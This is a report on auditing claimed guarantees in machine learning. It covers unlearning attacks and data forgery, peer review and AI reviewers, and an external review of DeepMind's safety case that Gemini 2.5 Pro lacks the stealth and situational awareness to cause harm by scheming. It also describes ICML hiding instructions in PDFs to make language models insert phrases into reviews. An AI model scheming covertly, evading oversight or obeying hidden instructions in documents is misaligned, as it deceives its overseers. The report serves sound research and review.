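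Gunn's own method instead aims to predict how a model would have behaved without certain data. It assumes "stability", which roughly means that a short Taylor series can capture the effects of small changes to the weight given to each record. Gunn measured stability on microgpt, a tiny language model trained on a list of names, and used the method to predict the model's loss on "max" after removing all 18 names that contain an x. The preparation took the equivalent of at least 500 training runs. Gunn calls the experiments minimal and leaves open how stability changes with model size, but a reviewer can at least see that stability should be measured on a larger model before trusting the theorem there.

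### Requests that react to the model

Many proofs assume that the list of deletions is fixed in advance. In practice, people may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them, and *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that they may also coordinate. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that such requests can break even an exact guarantee.

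They targeted SISA, which splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions by voting. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained it. If the deletion requests don't depend on the published models, the resulting models have exactly the same distribution as they would after full retraining, so epsilon and delta are both zero.

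Suppose a dataset contains 300 different records, each in two copies, and SISA splits it at random into three shards. Each model memorises its shard and outputs "don't know" for anything else. If the two copies of a record land in different shards, two of the three models vote for the right label. If they land in the same shard, which happens a third of the time, two models output "don't know", and so does the ensemble. The ensemble therefore gets about 200 of the 300 records right.

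A group of users then deletes both copies of every record the ensemble gets right. Both copies of each of the 100 or so remaining records share a shard, so the accuracy on them is zero. Full retraining would have reshuffled the data and got about two-thirds of them right. The chance that all 100 pairs would share a shard again is less than one in 10⁴⁷, so anyone who sees the zero accuracy knows that the company didn't retrain. The claim that the result is indistinguishable from retraining is therefore false, although the practical harm here is mainly a useless model, because no shard still contains a deleted record.

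Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA with real image networks, in a setting where the company publishes the model for each shard. Networks tend to be most confident about images they trained on, so the attackers used the models' confidence to guess each image's shard, then deleted only images from half of the shards. Under full retraining, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the others half of the time. Under SISA, the proportion differed from half on all three datasets.

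Their remedy is to hide the random choices made in training, such as the assignment of data to shards. They prove that if everything the company publishes is differentially private with respect to those choices, a guarantee for fixed requests extends to reactive ones. But they concede that the constants in the theorem are too large to be useful in most realistic settings. In the experiments, far less noise than the theorem requires stopped their attack, which is encouraging but shows only that one attack failed. Procedures that draw fresh noise after each request, like the one for the convex model, generally don't have this weakness to reactive requests.

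### What the weights can show

A company may have a sound unlearning procedure and not run it. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) considered a company that wants to claim it has unlearned a record without changing the model. They showed that nobody can tell from the final weights whether the company unlearned the record, because training with the record and training without it can lead to the same weights.

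This is possible because each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch. Two records with gradients 1 and 3 have an average gradient of 2, and so do two others with gradients 0 and 4. If someone wants the record with gradient 3 deleted, the company can alter its training log to show that it used the other two. It doesn't have to change the weights recorded before and after the step, and an auditor who repeats the step with the other two records gets the recorded result.

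Real gradients have thousands or millions of components, so the match is only approximate. Thudi and colleagues tried random batches without the deleted record and kept the one that matched most closely. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000, the forged step landed within about 0.000001 of the recorded weights. Larger batches made forging much easier, because their average gradients differ less.

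"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that the only auditable claim a company can make about unlearning is which algorithm it ran. This fits the definition of certified unlearning, which compares procedures, but it rules out the common shortcut in papers of showing that the final weights are close to those of a retrained model.

Later work has made forgery look harder. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the result of a training step varies when someone repeats it honestly, which can happen because hardware rounds the sums differently. Existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, and an auditor who used the variation to set the tolerance would catch those forgeries.

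Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved in *The Measure of Deception* that records that can imitate a given gradient are extremely rare. Their bound on how common these records are shrinks as the tolerance raised to the power (d − r)/2, where d is the number of values in a record and r depends on the model. With d = 10 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times tighter makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. They suggest that auditors look for unusual data in the log. That would probably miss the forgeries by Thudi and colleagues, which used ordinary records from the same dataset, so the size of the error is the better test for those.

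Both replies assume the auditor has the full training log, so they don't help a reviewer or member of the public who sees only the finished model. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a company prove it carried out the unlearning computation without revealing the data.

### Weak membership tests

Most practical methods for deep networks have no certificate, and researchers judge them with membership inference attacks. The attacker tries to distinguish records the model has unlearned from records it never saw. If unlearning worked perfectly, no attacker could beat the 50% accuracy of random guessing.

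Hayes and colleagues found that the usual version of this test is too weak because it applies one rule to every record, even though some images are much easier to classify than others. Suppose a network's normal confidence ranges evenly from 40% to 95% across images, and unlearning lowers it by 2 points on each image. The best single cut-off is right only 51.8% of the time, whereas an attacker who knows the normal confidence for each image would spot the drop every time.

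To build that stronger attack, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images from each, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. For each image, they compared 128 models that had unlearned it with 128 that had never seen it. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the usual attack dropped below 55%, but the stronger attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger. If the usual attack scored 54%, for example, the stronger one would score 58% to 62%. These methods remove much of the signal, but less than their designers' tests suggested. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the usual attack, which takes less compute, can still help to choose between them.

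The results for a language model were worse. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones, which included random strings and invented personal details, and then tried to unlearn the planted ones. Except on the random strings, the stronger attack always scored at least 80%. On the random strings, one unlearning method worked best after two passes over the data. Further passes pushed the model's error so high that the strings stood out again. Hayes and colleagues write in the results section that neither method successfully unlearned any examples, but in the discussion they write that this method unlearned the random strings at the second pass. The attack was based on only ten models of each kind, so its exact scores are less certain than those for images.

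Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for their data to be removed. Many methods keep a model accurate by training it further on the remaining data, which it then memorises more thoroughly. With one method, the attack became more successful on nearly 70% of the images that stayed in the training set. Testing only the deleted records would miss this.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and never used in training. On a small language model, it reached an overall F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of about 74% even after exact retraining. The attack presumably uses the original model as well as the retrained one, because the retrained model was trained on neither the deleted records nor the never-used ones and can't distinguish them on its own. Certified unlearning as defined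 above doesn't protect against that comparison, so someone who kept a copy of the original model can still infer which records were deleted.

### Language models that still know

A language model can stop answering a question but retain the answer. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained nine small language models on invented facts and then tried to remove some of the facts. For comparison, they trained reference models on the same material without those facts. They repeated this with different random seeds, which gave 45 cases and 820 unlearned models.

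A common test compares the unlearned model with the reference on the phrasings that training and unlearning used. When Yang and Yeung reworded the questions, models that had passed this test still assigned the supposedly forgotten facts about 17 times the probability of facts they had never learned (a gap of 2.82 nats). Methods that train a model to avoid particular phrasings did especially badly, and 77% to 87% of the models they produced failed on the reworded questions. Yang and Yeung also cite a 2025 finding by another team that storing a model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to reduce the computing resources it needs, often restores apparently forgotten knowledge.

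They had proposed their own certificate with three conditions. An unlearned model had to pass the test with reworded questions, have an error of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it should keep, and, after relearning the deleted facts, match the original model's behavior to within 0.5. Only 3 of the 820 models qualified. Yang and Yeung then applied the same conditions to the reference models, which show what successful unlearning should look like. The reference models met all three conditions in only 1 of the 45 cases.

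The certificate's thresholds were at fault because they required an unlearned model to have a lower error on the facts to keep than the original model, whose error on them was typically 1.20 nats.

Yang and Yeung then set new thresholds based on the reference models' scores and how much those scores varied across repeated retrainings. This time 38 models qualified, in 15 of the cases. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, which got the loosest threshold because its scores varied most across retrainings. When Yang and Yeung applied the tightest family threshold to all the models, only 4 qualified. Setting the new thresholds also requires a retrained model, which a company trying to avoid retraining won't have.

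Yang and Yeung showed that a model can pass tests that only query it while retaining the knowledge it was supposed to unlearn. They took the original model and lowered the scores of the forbidden answers by a fixed amount, leaving its knowledge intact. The altered model passed every such test in 12 of the 45 cases. They describe their certificate as a way to choose among candidate models produced in good faith, and say it makes no claim about privacy or the right to erasure. No theorem about deletion supports it, so "certificate" is a risky name.

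Complete ignorance of the deleted data can also be the wrong target. On TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark, the remaining data helps a model guess the deleted facts. A properly retrained model had an error of about 0.5 to 2 nats on those facts, compared with about 8 on new ones, so it would fail a test that required complete ignorance.

### Questions for the authors

- What is the reference procedure, and how accurate is it? The paper should report accuracy and running time at the stated epsilon, next to those of ordinary retraining.
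- What happens if the unlearning procedure starts from a blank model? If the result is just as good in the same number of steps, the procedure is a form of retraining.
- Which facts about training does the proof use, and how did the authors check them? Any bound on curvature or on the distance to the retrained model needs a number, a method of measurement and a chance of being wrong.
- Could the people requesting deletion see earlier versions of the model? If so, the proof has to allow for requests that depend on them.
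- Does the guarantee cover one release or all of them? The authors should also say what the company keeps, and whether an attacker may hold the original model.
- Did the membership test use a separate rule for each record? The paper should also give results for the most vulnerable records and for those that stayed in the training set.
- How do the original model and a retrained one score on the same tests? The original should fail and the retrained one should pass. For a large model, the authors can run this check on a smaller version.
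- Does the knowledge stay away when someone rewords the question, stores the weights at lower precision or briefly trains the model on related material?
- How could an outsider confirm that the company ran the procedure? If the only evidence is the final weights, the paper can describe a method of unlearning, but it can't show that a particular company used it.

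## Review rules for conferences and journals

A conference has to decide what to require from thousands of authors and volunteer reviewers, and that depends partly on how many errors reviewers already catch. The best evidence on human reviewers comes from medical journals, where researchers have planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers found.

### Planted errors

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

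Some of the reviewers received training between papers, but it barely helped. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, including one at the BMJ, and found no effect on report quality, although the trials varied a lot.

These counts probably understate what reviewers notice. A reviewer from one of the BMJ tests wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look for more. But Schroter and colleagues reported that reviewers who did not reject a paper noticed fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them spotted its biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who rejected it.

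Recent tests on machine learning papers mostly measure AI reviewers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors, each undermining a key claim, into peer-reviewed papers. The best of five models, GPT-5, identified 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers by members of their team, and their error-checker found 60%. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews a paper in several stages and can run code. It found 64% of 783 planted errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt.

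Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 15 machine learning preprints with 180 errors, such as flipped signs and misquoted sources, in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors with a prompt of almost a thousand lines, and 64% when asked only to write a referee report. Two smaller models that other teams had tuned for reviewing machine learning papers found less than 3%.

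| Test | Reviewer | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | People, medical paper | 2 of 8 | Not known |
| Schroter and colleagues | People, medical papers | About 3 of 9 | Not known |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | 39% | Not comparable, because the model lists ten guesses |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Checker built on GPT-5 | 60%, and 67% of mathematical errors | 17% of flags, on other papers |
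| Biswas and colleagues | AAAI-26 system | 64%, and 76% of correctness errors | Not measured on the planted errors |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | GPT-5.5, long prompt | 81%, and 91% of mathematical errors | 13% of flags, on clean copies |

The rows can't be used to compare people with machines, because the papers and errors differ from row to row. Nobody seems to have tested both on the same set of flawed machine learning papers.

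The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built would raise about 15,000 false alarms on the 19,619 submissions to ICLR 2026 if it flagged them at the rate it flagged published papers. Mathematical complaints may be the least reliable kind. Zubeldia and colleagues judged that 67% of the mathematical complaints leading models made about machine learning papers were false. They relied on the mathematics module of their own AI reviewer, so some of the complaints they judged false may have been right.

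Planted errors are also easier to find than most of the faults in this report, because the changed line no longer fits the rest of the paper. The theorem about condensed data has no such line, because it states its assumption about training and its conclusion follows from that assumption. *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that planting can produce errors that would not arise in practice.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that its first set of errors, in psychology papers, was too easy for current models to catch, and that making harder ones required deleting text as well as changing it. This suggests that AI reviewers notice a wrong statement more easily than a missing one. An unstated assumption is also missing text, so the 81% in the table probably overstates how often AI would catch an informal guarantee.

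### What the checklists ask

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist. One published copy, *paper information checklist*, includes the question "did you state the full set of assumptions of all theoretical results". It also requests complete proofs, and encourages a short sketch if they are in the supplement. ICML does not appear to ask authors a similar question. Its 2026 announcement focuses more on reviewing duties. Authors must nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper, and reviewers who neglect their work may have their own papers rejected.

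For most of the flawed theorems in this report, "yes" could have been a correct answer to the NeurIPS question. SmoothLLM states its assumption that suffixes stop working after k changes, and it includes the proof. The question covers whether assumptions are stated, but not whether they are true. A better version would ask what evidence shows that each assumption holds for the system in the experiments.

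Medical research offers some evidence that specific questions help reviewers. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared junior reviewers who used a structured online tool with journals' usual review process. The junior reviewers were more accurate at spotting inadequate reports of clinical trials. Spotting a missing item is easier than judging whether an assumption is plausible, so the benefit may be smaller when reviewers check theorems.

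### Claim labels and assumption tables

A conference could require a label on every central claim. Cases from earlier sections show how five labels would work:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Proved | Randomized smoothing keeps the same label for every change shorter than R |
| Proved under a tested assumption | Dolgova and Stich's unlearning certificate, which depends on a distance they estimated by experiment |
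| Proved under an untested assumption | Condensation protects privacy if training follows the exponential mechanism |
| Measured | An attack on distribution matching had an advantage of 1.06% |
| Conjectured | Undoing an InstaHide blend is as hard as a relative of the subset sum problem |

Labelling takes authors a few minutes per claim. The label should also appear in the abstract, because that is the part other papers repeat.

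Labels could put honest authors at a disadvantage, though. Reviewers often complain about missing guarantees, so a paper that labels its main claim "conjectured" could lose out to one that presents the same conjecture as a theorem. NeurIPS already partly addresses this problem by telling authors in its checklist that reviewers will be instructed "to not penalize honesty concerning limitations". A conference could extend that instruction to labels, but it would still need to check whether reviewers follow it.

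The label "tested" is also too vague by itself, because an assumption can be tested and fail, as SmoothLLM's did. The label should therefore include the result, such as "the attack still worked on 4.4% of copies after six changes".

A table of assumptions has room for that detail. For a model trained privately on hospital scans, it might begin like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | What would make it false |
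|---|---|---|
| Each scan joins each batch independently | The line of code that draws the batches | A faster program that shuffles the scans |
| Each patient has one scan | A count of repeated patient numbers | Patients who return |
| Attackers see only the final model | The release plan | Publishing earlier versions of the model |

Listing their assumptions would take most authors a few hours, but they can't list an assumption they haven't noticed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) found such omissions even in one of the most selective mathematics journals. It translated 50 theorems into Lean and used AI models to look for mistakes. Seven of the papers had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false, though most of these omissions were trivial.

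Even an incomplete table would help, because it gives the reviewer specific statements to question. Requiring one may be the most worthwhile rule considered here, since it takes little work and addresses faults that reviewers can miss when a proof is correct.

### Attacks, code and audits

Requiring an adaptive evaluation would change little by itself, because nearly all papers on image defences already included one by 2020, and better attacks still broke many of the defences. The term "adaptive" is also easy to use loosely, as when Sabre's designers applied it to picking the best of several standard attacks. A useful rule would require authors to report what they changed in the attack to target their defence, and whether the same attack succeeds against a defence already known to be weak.

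Attacking their own system takes authors days to weeks, plus computing time, which is hardest for small groups. More seriously, authors have little reason to try hard, and a conference can't measure their effort. It could instead commission outside researchers to attack the few papers it is considering for awards. *Privacy for Free* would have faced such an attack before it won its prize.

For privacy claims, a conference could require released code and an audit. Authors would run the audit, which takes about 8 GPU hours, and reviewers would only have to read the result. The rule should also require a second audit of a deliberately broken copy of the code, for example one with a tenth of the noise. If the audit misses that fault, its result on the real code is weak evidence.

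Some companies and hospitals can't release their code, so a strict rule requiring it would exclude their work from the conference. An exception is reasonable if they claim privacy only for the algorithm as printed. Readers may also treat a passed audit as proof, so the paper should label the result "measured".

### Formal proofs and proof reviewers

Until recently, requiring authors to supply a machine-checked proof would have excluded almost everyone. The cost has fallen quickly. In tests, KAPPA's first check of a paper cost less than $70, and by October 2026 one AI system had produced formal proofs for 40 of 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*.

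Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that mathematicians who report results obtained with AI should have to formalize them, because AI-written proofs often contain subtle errors. The Leiden Declaration, a milder statement of norms that mathematicians issued in June 2026, calls for formalization where feasible and appropriate. Boldt answers the objection that a special burden on AI users is unfair by arguing that they did less work and that journals need protection from a flood of quick, poor papers. For machine learning, a better reason to ask for a formal proof is that a consequential decision depends on the theorem. For example, a hospital may release patient data because of a privacy proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

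A formal proof would not have caught the worst errors described in this report. The condensation theorem would probably pass, since its weakness is an assumption that Lean would accept. The formal statement can also be wrong. In the *Annals* project, people wrote and reviewed all 50 statements by hand, and the AI audits still found mistakes in 11 of them. Requiring formal proofs for every theorem would favour topics that Lean's library already covers. A conference could reasonably ask for a formal proof when a theorem is the main reason to trust a system, and let authors explain why they can't provide one.

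Another option is to assign one reviewer to check only the proof. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* similarly suggests that biology journals could hire statistical editors to vet every manuscript. A proof reviewer would have time to read the appendix and would not have to judge whether the work is new or important.

Finding enough qualified proof reviewers is difficult. If a fifth of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had a central theorem, the conference would need about 3,900 extra reviews. Assigning proof reviewers only after a first round of rejections would reduce that number, perhaps to a third. A reviewer who reads only the proof may approve a correct proof of the wrong property, so proof reviewers should also receive the abstract's claim and the table of assumptions, and say whether the theorem supports the claim.

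### A track for refutations

Even with these rules, some false guarantees will get through. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that conferences have no good way to correct them afterwards. Journals can attach a correction or force a retraction, but the largest machine learning conferences leave both to the authors.

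*Privacy for Free* is one of their examples. Another concerns a formula in a well-known OpenAI paper about training models to summarise text. In "best-of-n" sampling, a model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the best. The paper gave the distance between the original distribution of answers and the new one (the KL divergence) as

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Later work showed that the formula gives only an upper bound on the distance. For example, if the model always writes the same answer, picking the best of four changes nothing, so the distance is zero, but the formula gives 0.64. Other researchers had built on the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no one who had checked how their results would change.

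Under the proposal, conferences would review critiques separately, judge whether they are rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant, and link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises. The original authors would take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that ordinary reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised paper or connected to it. Critiques published elsewhere also attract little attention. One in the online journal *Distill* had 2% as many citations as the paper it answered.

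A dedicated track would most help rebuttals of single papers, such as *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, because these are harder to publish. Critics could object that conferences already publish important refutations, such as the 2018 ICML study that attacked nine defences, but that study covered a whole line of research.

A track might also attract petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a team that claimed to have broken an image defence called *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. Errors like these are a good reason to review refutations, since a blog post or social media thread gets no review. Requiring critics to release their attack code would also help.

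NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track, but no major conference appears to have adopted it in 2026. The Overleaf copy of the NeurIPS 2026 template has options for position papers, datasets, creative AI and education, with no sign of one for refutations. As partial substitutes, authors can now choose "Negative Results" as a contribution type under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines or publish in the journal *TMLR*, which invites studies that try to reproduce earlier results. NeurIPS (2026) selected 64 *TMLR* papers for presentation at the conference. Neither route attaches the criticism to the original paper, so a reader who finds the original may never learn that someone has refuted it.

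### AI reviewers and AI proof checkers

Conferences differ on how much reviewers may use AI. ICLR allowed it in 2026 if reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. ICML had two policies, one that banned AI and one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs that would make a language model include certain phrases in its review.

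*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules on LLM use. The penalty gives reviewers a strong reason to comply, but it punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong and does not reflect the quality of the rejected papers. The detection method catches only reviewers who give the PDF to a model and paste its output into their review.

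The AAAI conference instead supplied the AI reviews itself. Its system reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review stage for less than $1 each. The AI gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than human ones for finding technical errors, but thought them more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. Among committee members, 49% agreed that the AI had missed points a person would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

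Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that current AI systems should not write reviews. They found that AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do, so a second AI review adds less. The difference was small among real reviews at ICLR 2026 (average similarity was 0.486 for AI reviews and 0.467 for human ones) and larger in their simulations.

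Their other experiment, which matters more for guarantees, had a language model rewrite 60 papers without adding new results, for about 25 cents each. AI reviewers then scored the papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Some of the rewriting may have made the papers clearer, but it also added words such as "strong" and "robust". If such words help to raise scores, AI reviewers would reward the overstatement that a good reviewer should challenge.

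Baumann and colleagues argue that likely progress in AI doesn't justify using a system that fails today. To the objection that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent, they respond that human errors differ from person to person and partly cancel out, whereas models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. However, they accept AI for tasks where a person can quickly check the output.

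Proof checking can be such a task, because a reviewer doesn't have to trust a checker that gives a counterexample or names the step that fails. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checker called OSVerify that found a significant mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints released by OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived. In another AI-assisted proof, OSVerify caught an error that broke the argument after three reviews by other AI tools had found nothing.

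These successes don't show how often such a checker raises false alarms. Under a sensible rule, the conference would send the checker's complaints to the authors first and let a complaint affect the decision only after a person has confirmed it. The conference should also use a checker that the authors haven't used, since they will already have fixed most of what theirs can find.

An experiment at NeurIPS 2026, which Baumann and colleagues praise, may provide better evidence on AI assistance. It randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help, or with structured AI help. Senior reviewers judged the reviews without knowing which group each came from. A similar experiment could also include papers with false guarantees, with their authors' agreement, and count how many of these guarantees each group catches.

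### A model review paragraph

Whatever rules a conference adopts, a reviewer still has to tell the authors what is wrong. The paragraph below, about an invented paper on private training with hospital scans, separates the method from the guarantee, identifies the exact gap between them, and offers a fix that requires no new experiments.

> The training method is simple, and raising accuracy from 71% to 78% would be useful to hospitals even without the theorem. I am concerned about the abstract's claim that the released models "guarantee privacy for every patient". Theorem 2 proves only that epsilon is 2 and delta is one in a million if each patient has one scan and each scan joins each batch independently. The code shuffles the scans and cuts them into batches, and some patients have several scans, so the theorem does not cover the models in the experiments. Could the authors retrain with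 independent sampling or calculate epsilon for shuffled batches, counting all of a patient's scans together? If neither is practical, they could claim the guarantee only for the algorithm as printed, under the theorem's assumptions, and report the attack results as measurements, for the most exposed patients as well as the average. Any of these changes would resolve my concern, and I would raise my score without asking for a smaller epsilon. I checked the proof of Theorem 2 but not Lemma 5, on which it depends, so someone else should check that lemma before the paper is accepted.

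## Reviewing a safety case for an AI system

A safety case is an argument, made claim by claim with evidence, that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose. An AI company might write one to decide whether its staff may start working with a new model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, and the idea has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Few AI safety cases rely on a theorem, but they can fail in the same five places as a guarantee in a paper.

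### Claims, arguments and defeaters

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a small drone and the claim that it can fly safely in the current wind. The evidence might be a wind reading of 6 metres per second and test flights in winds of 10 metres per second. The argument would then be that a drone that coped with the stronger wind can cope with the current one.

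A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. Gohar and colleagues give an example that challenges the claim: there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. Others might challenge the evidence (the wind gauge stood behind a building) or the argument (the test flights carried no cargo). The operator can respond by collecting more evidence, changing the drone or narrowing the claim, perhaps to flights below 30 metres. If some risk remains, someone has to decide openly to accept it.

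Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method in which the writers of a safety case search for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong) as they write it. They must also give an argument connecting each piece of evidence to a claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as leaving no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the evidence does not justify the conclusion.

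Other people need to be able to check the list of defeaters. Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers to produce 16 criteria for recording them. The record should state who raised the doubt, when it applies, how the authors answered it and how much risk is left. Gohar and colleagues would also keep rejected doubts in the record. That seems wise for AI systems, because a good reason to dismiss a doubt about one version of a model may not hold for the next.

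### What changes for the reviewer

A reviewer can still restate the main claim, test its assumptions and check whether the tested system is the one people will use. But a safety case supports a decision, so the reviewer also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for it. The same test results might be enough to justify letting ten researchers use a model, but not giving it access to a bank's payment system.

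A company that writes a safety case also has more at stake than researchers who submit a paper. The researchers want the paper accepted, but the company has usually already paid for the model and wants to use it.

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

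Safety engineers call this kind of rubber-stamping "paper safety". Barrett and colleagues recommend that an outside reviewer start by trying to show that the system is unsafe, to offset the safety case writers' wish to confirm that it is safe.

Much of the evidence may also be private, such as security settings or internal test results that the company has good reason not to publish. When a conference paper comes without code, a reviewer can ask the authors to narrow the claim. For safety cases, Barrett and colleagues ask developers to say that private evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

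Finally, a safety case for one version of a model may not apply after the next update, unlike a correct theorem, which stays true.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way even if it had such goals. This avoids the harder task of proving that the model's goals are good. The argument has two branches:

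1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

If both branches are true, the conclusion follows.

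Six people reviewed the case, each for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. They each read it alone first to avoid copying one another's doubts. The combined list from this first reading already included many of the problems they later worked out in detail. DeepMind explained what it meant by the main claim before the review began and had the chance to comment on a draft. Barrett and colleagues report no reply to their findings. One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, co-created Assurance 2.0, so the reviewers' complaints that the case departs from the recommended format deserve less weight than those about its substance.

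The reviewers also praise the case for its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and they commend DeepMind for releasing the tests and stating possible defeaters. They label 10 of the 20 defeaters on their list as ones DeepMind had already raised.

Their main findings fit the five places where a guarantee can fail:

| Place | Finding | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The case does not define "severe harm" | Set a threshold in deaths, injuries or money |
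| Assumptions | The premise that human oversight prevents severe harm rests on an analogy | Measure how often reviewers catch planted sabotage |
| Proof | The argument fails if the model can do without the one ability it lacks | Argue that the model lacks both abilities |
| System | The tests mainly cover the model alone, and the case does not describe the deployment | Test the model with its tools and memory, or narrow the claim |
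| Reported result | The main claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | Put the limit in the main claim |

DeepMind had defined severe harm elsewhere as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and had left society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers needed a number to test the claim, so they counted harm as severe if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

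The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers sketched a deployed system with eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the model's work. DeepMind tested only one of them, the language model. The other components can make up for abilities the model lacks. For instance, if an engineer runs an agent with a privileged account and open internet access, the agent doesn't need much awareness or stealth to do damage.

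The argument is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities, lacking either one is enough to prevent it. The reviewers' logical objection is that either requirement could be wrong. Suppose there is an 80% chance that stealth is necessary and, independently, an 80% chance that awareness is. Showing that the model lacks stealth then gives 80% confidence in safety, while showing that it lacks both gives 96%. DeepMind had tested both abilities, so it could have made the stronger argument with the same tests, if those tests are convincing.

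The reviewers understood from DeepMind that the main claim was intentionally worded more broadly than the argument, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That makes the premise about oversight even more important.

### Do past accidents defeat the premise?

DeepMind reasoned that because people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. A diagram in its paper labels the support for the premise about people as "threat modelling and examples". But the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they call an intuitive analogy, saying that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company.

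Barrett and colleagues offer two accidents as counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary checks without any stealth.

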